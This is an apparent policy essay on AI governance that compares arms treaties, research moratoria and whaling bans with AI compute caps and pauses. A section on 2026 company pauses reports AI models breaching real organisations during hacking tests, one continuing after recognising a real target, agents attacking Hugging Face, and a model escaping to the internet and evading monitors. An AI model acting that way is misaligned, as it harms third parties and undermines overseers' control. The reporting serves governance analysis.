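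By this test, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Trade is a crude measure, and some of the zombies were useful in other ways. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, never achieved much free trade but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Even so, judging organisations only by whether they exist would count every zombie as a success and miss nearly four-fifths of the failures and half-failures in this sample.

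Gray traces the difference mainly to staff. Organisations did better when their secretariat had real authority and was based in a city where able people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department attaches to postings there. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the AI companies, so it might struggle to hire wherever it was based. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary lull from a decline. For an AI regime, the obvious measure would be the number of inspections each year.

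### Do treaties change what states do?

The broadest review of whether treaties work is discouraging. Mathieu Poirier of York University, who co-wrote it, described it in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. His team searched about 24,000 records, found 224 relevant studies, and pooled the results of the 82 that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no significant effect in the intended direction, and a few may have done harm.

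Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was a mechanism that let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific sanction. Treaties negotiated among a handful of countries also did better than those with hundreds of participants, which is a reason to favour a US-Chinese core. Researchers found larger effects when they evaluated a treaty early, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants a durable control. Poirier suspects that the attention surrounding the negotiations matters more than the law that follows, in which case much of the benefit would come at the start.

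This evidence doesn't rule out an effective security treaty. A pooled average can hide a great success among several failures, and it is hard to know what states would have done without a treaty. Enforcement may also appear to make treaties work because governments accept sanctions more readily when they already intend to comply. Studying individual regimes gives a better idea of why some last.

### Four regimes

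The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is meant to keep new states from getting nuclear weapons. A series of treaties limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arms. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans a whole class of weapon, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Regime, and when it took effect | What it forbids | Who verifies | What a cheat gains | Who cheated or left | Position in 2026 |
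|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1970 | Spreading nuclear weapons to further states | International inspectors, in states without the bomb | A nuclear deterrent | Iraq, Libya and Iran broke inspection rules; North Korea left | In force, with no end date |
| US-Russian limits, from 1972 | Arms above agreed ceilings | The two rivals themselves | Little, once both can retaliate | Each accused the other of cheating; the US left two treaties | New START expired on 5 February |
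| BWC, 1975 | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate | A secret weapon of doubtful use | The Soviet Union and Iraq cheated | In force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Making and using most ozone-depleting chemicals | States report, and scientists sample the air | Money | Some Chinese factories made banned CFC-11; nobody left | In force, with most of the phase-out complete |

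**The NPT** divides its members into five states that had already tested nuclear weapons and the rest, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and only North Korea joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and then built one. Many countries never wanted a bomb, though, and others relied on a superpower's protection. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that the regime worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, rewarding states that complied and threatening those that didn't. The treaty was also easy for them to support because it let them keep their own arsenals.

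Inspection methods have also needed fixing. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, although joining it is voluntary.

**US-Russian arms limits** are a closer model for an AI agreement between rivals, because each side restrained itself. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty lasted nearly 30 years, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty 31, and START I and New START 15 each, for a total of four endings in about 91 treaty-years. If the chance of ending were the same every year, it would be 4.4%, and a new treaty would have a 41% chance of lasting 20 years. Newly created US government agencies have almost the same odds. The two START treaties ended on schedule, so the 4.4% figure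 partly reflects the durations that negotiators chose.

New START allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The two presidents had already used the single five-year extension the treaty permitted. When the treaty expired, its limits had been in place for several years without most of its verification.

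Cheating on warhead limits mattered less than cheating would in other areas, because a state whose submarines can survive a first strike gains little from a few hundred extra warheads. Emery-Xu and colleagues think these diminishing returns made the START treaties possible. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also helped, because neither side had to arm against a growing number of other nuclear states.

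The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can hide a large violation when a treaty has no verification. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, then set up a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no right to inspect. They learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

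Inspectors would find the BWC hard to police, partly because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. An AI agreement that allowed medical models and banned general ones would face the same difficulty.

**The Montreal Protocol** succeeded, unlike the average environmental treaty. A few companies made most of the chemicals it controls, and they could sell replacements. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, the best-known group of these chemicals. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and a fund pays poorer countries to convert their factories. Russia missed its 1996 deadline but stopped production around 2000, after foreign donors paid to close its plants.

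The Montreal Protocol's most useful feature for AI governance is its rule for tightening limits. Members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the protocol already covers. A two-thirds vote, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, binds every member without a new treaty. Within a few years, members had replaced the original target of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out. A compute cap that falls over time would need a similar rule. But the United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them, and if only those two countries are decisive, a change would pass only when both agree.

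### The missing substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Their list of arms treaties goes back to the mid-nineteenth century. If they are right, the prospects for any cap on advanced AI are worse.

Three apparent examples of great powers giving up useful weapons involved weapons that had limited military value at the time. The great powers gave up biological weapons, which could harm the attacker's own side and did the same job less well than nuclear weapons. British analysts at the time saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beyond what the hydrogen bomb already provided. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few planners wanted them. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that didn't work well, and the United States withdrew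 when they began to look workable.

Several other cases deserve a hearing:

- **Battleships.** In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their fleets of battleships, then the main measure of naval power. They scrapped ships, suspended most new construction for ten years, and limited the size of ships and guns. Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.
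- **Intermediate-range missiles.** The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the production and flight-testing of ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Washington and Moscow destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and stationed inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants.
- **Chemical weapons.** The convention that took effect in 1997 sends international inspectors into the great powers' own facilities. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, six years after Russia.

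The weapons banned by the last two treaties had clear substitutes. Both superpowers kept missiles on ships, aircraft and long-range launchers, and had better weapons than poison gas. The two treaties still weaken the related argument that great powers will not accept intrusive inspection, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves list the chemical convention as a precedent for international verification. The ABM Treaty was also stricter than they suggest. It banned developing, testing and deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile systems. The United States used satellites to detect a forbidden radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down.

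The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample to the claim that major powers accept limits only on weapons they can replace. Admirals at the time did not think anything else could replace a battle fleet, and the United States could have outbuilt everyone. But the treaty left each country with a large fleet, so it limited a race without asking anyone to give up battleships. The signatories also soon competed in cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, which turned out to be better substitutes than many had expected. The claim still holds in a narrower form, since nobody has yet found a case in which major powers agreed to stay permanently below a level of military power that they could have reached no other way.

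How worrying the lack of successful restraint is depends on how many chances there have been, and few technologies are both powerful and irreplaceable. If, for illustration, there had been five chances and restraint had failed every time, a true success rate as high as 45% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The record is a reason to doubt that a cap is likely, but it contains far too few cases to show that one is impossible. The argument that treaties succeed when a weapon has a substitute also risks being circular, because nearly every weapon has some substitute, and one can usually find it after a treaty has succeeded.

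People disagree about whether advanced AI has a substitute. If a superintelligence would obey whoever built it, nothing else offers the same power, and precedent suggests that states won't give it up. If its builders couldn't control it, it would resemble a biological weapon that spreads to the attacker's own population, and rivals might give it up for the same reason. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can doubt a weapon's value and still build it in secret, in case the other side is doing so.

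### From bombs to data centres

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to keep dangerous AI away from other countries, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons, and also restrain the two leading countries themselves, as New START did. The nuclear powers used separate treaties for these two jobs, and the NPT has proved more durable than New START.

The chip supply chain makes an AI regime easier to monitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that tracking goods across borders is much less intrusive than watching what a state does inside its territory. They report that some analysts think a running ledger of the chips used in certain kinds of AI training might be feasible, because the supply chain has several chokepoints. A supplier could also refuse to sell to countries outside the regime, as members of the Montreal Protocol refuse to trade with non-members. But this advantage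 can fade. They note that the strict Western export control system, CoCom, gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War, and they suggest that non-proliferation may take more effort to maintain as the danger seems to shrink.

Restraining the leaders in AI is harder, because the gains from cheating may be much larger. Nuclear arsenals reached a size beyond which more weapons added little, but nobody knows whether AI has a similar plateau. If each improvement brings a further military advantage, the temptation to break a limit grows with the value of the advances it prevents.

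Emery-Xu and colleagues list the questions rivals would ask before accepting any verified limit. Rivals would compare the time needed to discover a violation with the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to reach the forbidden capability. They would also ask whether they could stop the violator between discovery and breakout, how badly off they would be if the regime collapsed, and how to establish the regime from the present situation.

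The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. The table gives illustrative breakout times for a compute limit, assuming a hidden cluster of H100 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Its first threshold, 10^24 FLOP, is the cap in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
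|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Monthly inspections would come too late to stop most of these clusters from crossing the cap. Crossing it would not matter much by itself, because dozens of existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP. A violator looking for a decisive lead would have to train well past the cap, which gives inspectors months or years to find the hidden cluster if it is small. That time shrinks as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, the times in the last column fall to those in the middle column after about four years.

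Such speeds also make the notice period in a withdrawal clause less protective. The NPT requires three months' notice, and so did New START. A state that left an AI agreement with 100,000 chips already running could complete more than seven runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Members might therefore want physical safeguards that keep working during the notice period. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention training runs that can start only with digital keys from several governments, and data centres that each rival could destroy with conventional weapons. They add that such technology would have to be transparent enough for adversaries to trust, which would also make it easier to sabotage.

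The regime's collapse would be a more awkward problem, because a cap holds the leader back while others catch up. If the cap fails, several countries may be close to the same dangerous threshold, all with a reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a verified limit could even maximise the number of competitors in that position. As an alternative, they consider an international monopoly on the most advanced AI, modelled on a failed American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under one international authority. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but whoever captured it would hold enormous power. They conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

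An agreement that needs the consent of two governments may also not last, even if each is unlikely to leave in a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 2% chance of leaving each year. The agreement then has a 45% chance of lasting 20 years. To raise that to 90%, each government would have to keep its annual chance of leaving to about 0.25%, through five American presidential elections and at least one change of leader in China.

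### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not agreed to any limits. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

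After their September summit in Washington, the United States and China formally announced the dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would be held by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one that calls it an "AI Dialogue". Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, without mentioning limits or inspections.

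On 10 November Bessent described in more detail what he expected from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

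Even a hotline depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be about as much as current relations allow.

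Unlike the four regimes, the dialogue forbids nothing, so there is nothing to verify or violate. It could still matter as a first step. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic arms nine years later. If AI methods improved threefold a year for nine years, the same training run would achieve almost 20,000 times as much effective compute by the end. Negotiators who start with a similar step on AI would therefore have to agree on limits much faster.

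Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, explains why the United States and China may not agree to international controls on AI. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies internationally when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. The institute expects serious governance to come only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing becomes politically harder than coordinating.

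### What the United Nations can enforce

The UN has created two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can inspect a data centre or punish a state. Chatham House warns that seeking consensus can reduce UN agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

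The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member state. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, so the Council can't enforce an AI agreement against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. A veto can also weaken enforcement against a smaller state, as it did in 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 15 years.

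When its permanent members agree, the UN Security Council can move faster than a treaty conference. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors and to pass laws for that purpose. The United States and China could use the same route to extend rules on dangerous AI models to every other country, including those that had never signed an agreement.

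## How long have pauses and bans on technologies held?

Arms treaties mostly limit weapons that states already have, whereas a halt to AI development would have to stop people from creating something new. Biologists have more experience with that kind of halt than diplomats do. Over the past fifty years, they have paused or banned several lines of research, some for months and others for decades. The ban on commercial whaling is also a useful comparison because it shut down a working industry and one of the main whaling countries later withdrew.

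| Case | Dates | What it stopped | Penalty | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 1974 to February 1975 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | None | Scientists agreed on containment rules |
| US gain-of-function pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | New federal funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Loss of funding | Case-by-case review replaced it |
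| 14-day limit on embryo research | In British law since 1990 | Growing a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days | Up to ten years in prison in Britain | Still law, but under pressure since 2016 |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | Since the late 1990s | Creating a cloned child | Prison in many countries, but no US federal ban | No confirmed breach |
| Commercial whaling moratorium | Since the 1985–86 season | Hunting large whales for profit | None of its own, though the US threatened sanctions | Norway and Iceland opted out, and Japan left in 2019 |

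### Two pauses that ended in rules

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape and spread. No law backed the request, but no one is known to have ignored it. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the years as the feared accidents did not happen.

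This moratorium was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work and the letter also called for a meeting to reconsider the pause. A technical fix then helped to end it. One idea at Asilomar was to do the riskier experiments in bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

The pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer. In this debate, the term means giving a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. The White House stopped new funding for some of this research in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories and years of argument over experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The pause halted 21 projects at first, and the NIH later let about half of them continue. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on.

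After 38 months, the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding, but the rules remained unsettled. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. This second pause began more than ten years after the first, and most researchers still had not accepted a common definition of the dangerous experiments.

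### Fourteen days

An American advisory board proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, a year after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The limit is based on the appearance, at about two weeks, of the primitive streak, a faint band of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail line. After that, an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so some people think this is when an individual begins to exist. The limit is also easy to apply, because an inspector only has to count days.

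At least a dozen countries wrote the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory into law. Others, including the United States, left it to professional guidelines. For decades the limit did not restrict research in practice, because embryos rarely survived in the laboratory for much longer than a week.

In May 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day limit. Other groups have since kept monkey embryos alive for 20 days or more, which suggests that human embryos could survive longer too. Scientists would learn a lot from studying the third and fourth weeks, when the main organs start to form and some miscarriages and birth defects originate.

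Pressure to change the 14-day limit on growing human embryos soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work and suggested that regulators might allow particular projects after public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024.

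Researchers also found a way to learn about later development without breaking the rule. They can now grow stem cells into structures that resemble an embryo of about two weeks. Many laws don't count these models as embryos, so the time limit doesn't apply to them. A compute cap has the same weakness if developers can reach the same capability using few of the operations the cap counts.

Britain has kept the limit for 36 years. If the chance of abandoning it were the same every year, a record that long would make an annual chance above about 8% unlikely. But the limit has only constrained anyone since 2016, and those ten years alone are compatible with an annual chance as high as 26%.

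The years when no one could reach the limit may still have helped. Parliament could pass it easily because no researcher had to give anything up, and by 2016 a regulator and a licensing system were in place and a generation of scientists was used to the limit. The New York team stopped even though no federal law required it to. This supports setting limits on AI above what today's systems can do, before anyone has a strong interest in breaking them. But the argument may reopen soon after systems approach those limits. The first major guidelines to loosen the embryo limit came only five years after researchers first grew embryos close to it.

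### Strong rules or weak temptation?

The threat of prison can't be the whole reason the bans on growing human embryos past 14 days and creating a cloned child have held. Britain punishes both with up to ten years in prison, and the United States has no federal criminal ban on either, yet there is no confirmed breach in either country. The comparison is rough, because American scientists also answer to funders, journals and state laws.

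Human cloning offers little to anyone tempted to try it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages, and couples who can't conceive have safer options.

Editing the genes of human embryos was much easier, and restraint broke down sooner. At a summit in December 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety questions were resolved. Less than three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited with CRISPR. Because the tool was cheap and widely available, he could break a worldwide norm with only a small team. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

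Whaling is the only case in the table in which a ban closed an established business. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Most countries that obeyed had little whaling left to give up, and Britain, the United States and Australia had already stopped. Those that still wanted to hunt found ways to do so. Norway lodged an objection, as the rules allow, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission and later rejoined with a reservation. Japan dropped its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. American boats soon took over those fishing grounds anyway, so the threat lost its force.

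In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. The commission's moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted about 40 years for most of the world. Japan observed it for only about 31 years, if we ignore the research hunts, because it kept whaling commercially under its objection until 1988.

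The long-lived bans seem to have lasted mainly because people had little to gain by breaking them. Penalties worked best on those who were only mildly tempted, and outside pressure can keep a reluctant country in compliance for a while, as it did with Japan. A ban can also keep the forbidden technology unattractive. Few investors will pay to improve human cloning, for example, while the product is illegal. A ban on dangerous AI would have less of this effect, because companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of the equipment and skills are also useful for permitted AI.

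### The pause that nobody took

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

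No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI said in April that it was not training GPT-5, but it presented this as its own plan. Google said in May that it was already training its next large model, Gemini. No model clearly better than GPT-4 came out during the six months, so someone who looked only at releases might have concluded that the developers had complied.

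Berg's letter and the 2023 letter both relied on persuasion alone, but Berg's came from people who did the experiments themselves, and Berg had already put off one of his own. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no training run to stop, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known, registered a new AI company that month. The 2023 letter also asked rival businesses to give up revenue, and it didn't explain how to tell whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4 before training it.

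### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading developers did pause some of their work in 2026. This was the position in early December.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some training | New safeguards, then manual review or better monitoring |
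| OpenAI, August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned runs | A stricter security standard |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Finding and closing escape routes |
| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |

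On 23 July Anthropic halted tests of its models' hacking ability after finding suspicious transcripts, Hamit reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic called this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, though one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions online.

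By 31 August Anthropic had resumed outside testing. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new safeguard that blocks apparent escape attempts before they happen and alerts a person. Anthropic had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, most of that training had restarted, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Mills and Sabin point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

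OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused training for two weeks. It did so because OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Any work involving Astra had to meet the strictest security standard, and OpenAI said "a significant number of workloads" would stay paused until they met it.

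**OpenAI in September.** A few weeks later, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which they did in several ways. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

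This pause ended when training resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn of this until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists that decision among a summer of incidents that also involved models from Google and Meta. Halting a release is a weaker step than pausing training, because the company can still use and improve the model internally.

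Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei might extend the training delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

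Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The same objection applies to the other three pauses, though outsiders could partly confirm the incidents that preceded OpenAI's two.

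These pauses show that a developer can stop important training runs, restart them after repairs, and withstand the losses. They provide very little evidence about an enforced pause, because in each case the company that wanted to resume also decided when to do so. Nobody has tested whether a developer would stop against its will, stay stopped for years while a rival continued, or let inspectors confirm that its chips were idle. The pauses were also far too short to have much effect on the course of AI development. If training methods improve threefold a year, the gain is about 3% in 11 days and 13% in six weeks.

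Amodei does not see his company's delay as a step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also asks for laws to slow development, including one option that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research, because it rewards developers for making their systems safer. He suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause was necessary. With penalties, this would be an enforced pause that a company could no longer end simply by declaring itself satisfied.

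### What builds up during a pause

A pause can also fail when it ends. If it stops only large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause is lifted, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once.

Suppose that each year the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. After a two-year pause that covers only large training runs, the next model could have 144 times the effective compute of the last one. A system that would have arrived in the third year without a pause could still arrive then. People would have gained two years without more powerful systems, but lost the chance to study the intermediate ones and correct their faults. The hopeful argument for alignment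 relies on each generation of systems helping people to check a slightly more capable one, and the pause would replace several small increases in capability with one very large one.

| What the pause limits | Possible jump in effective compute after two years |
|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 144-fold |
| Training runs and research, with methods improving 26% a year | 25-fold |
| Training runs and growth in the supply of chips | 9-fold |
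| All three | 1.6-fold |

The top row probably overstates the danger. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, though they would still want many to run existing ones. Some methods may be hard to discover without large experiments. Developers might also increase the size of training runs in several smaller steps after the pause, because a run a hundred times larger than any before could easily fail. But a developer that feared its rivals would have a reason to skip some of these steps.

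Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described this danger in 2023. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He wrote that if the choice were his alone, the world would pause general improvements in AI, production of the most useful chips, and important advances in algorithms. The pause would end when people knew how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before they went beyond that point. He thought this sequence of pauses and small steps might take decades.

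He worried about a partial pause that banned only large training runs. It might end because someone found a method that the ban didn't technically cover, because weak safety measures looked good enough, or because people concluded that the pause's advocates had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if nobody had paused.

Karnofsky nevertheless thought an American law against training runs beyond the current frontier would probably be good, even without limits on chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but the second looks more plausible since Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI.

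A pause could address the catch-up problem by limiting chips and research too, as both Karnofsky's ideal pause and MIRI's draft agreement do. In the illustration, these limits remove nearly all of the jump. They would also make the pause much harder to adopt. Stopping the growth of AI hardware for ten years would badly damage Nvidia and the factories that make its chips, and voters who support a pause in principle might not accept the losses. A milder version would let companies keep selling chips with built-in monitoring. Those chips would still accumulate, but a regulator might be able to control how quickly developers start using them after the pause.

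Some advocates of a pause reply that they never proposed to lift every limit at once. They see a pause as a stopgap while governments build a permanent system that would let development continue in stages. Opponents answer that the permanent system may never be built, which would lead to the sudden restart that both sides want to avoid. Some opponents also fear that a pause would never end.

The end of Japan's pause on commercial whaling shows that an industry need not surge when a pause ends. There were more whales to hunt after three decades of recovery, but Japan's first full-year commercial quota was 383 whales, compared with roughly 600 a year under its last research programmes. By then the fleet was old and few Japanese people ate whale meat. By contrast, under a pause that covered only AI training, the AI industry would gain customers and data centres each year.

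## Why does competition wear commitments down?

A developer that voluntarily pauses loses ground to every rival that doesn't. It bears that loss alone, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from any reduction in the risk of catastrophe. That reduction may be very small if the rivals carry on. A commitment can therefore weaken under competition even if the people who made it were sincere and still believe in it.

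### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. The model has four variables:

- ***n*** is the number of teams.
- ***µ*** sets how much skill varies. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
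- ***s*** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- ***e*** is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

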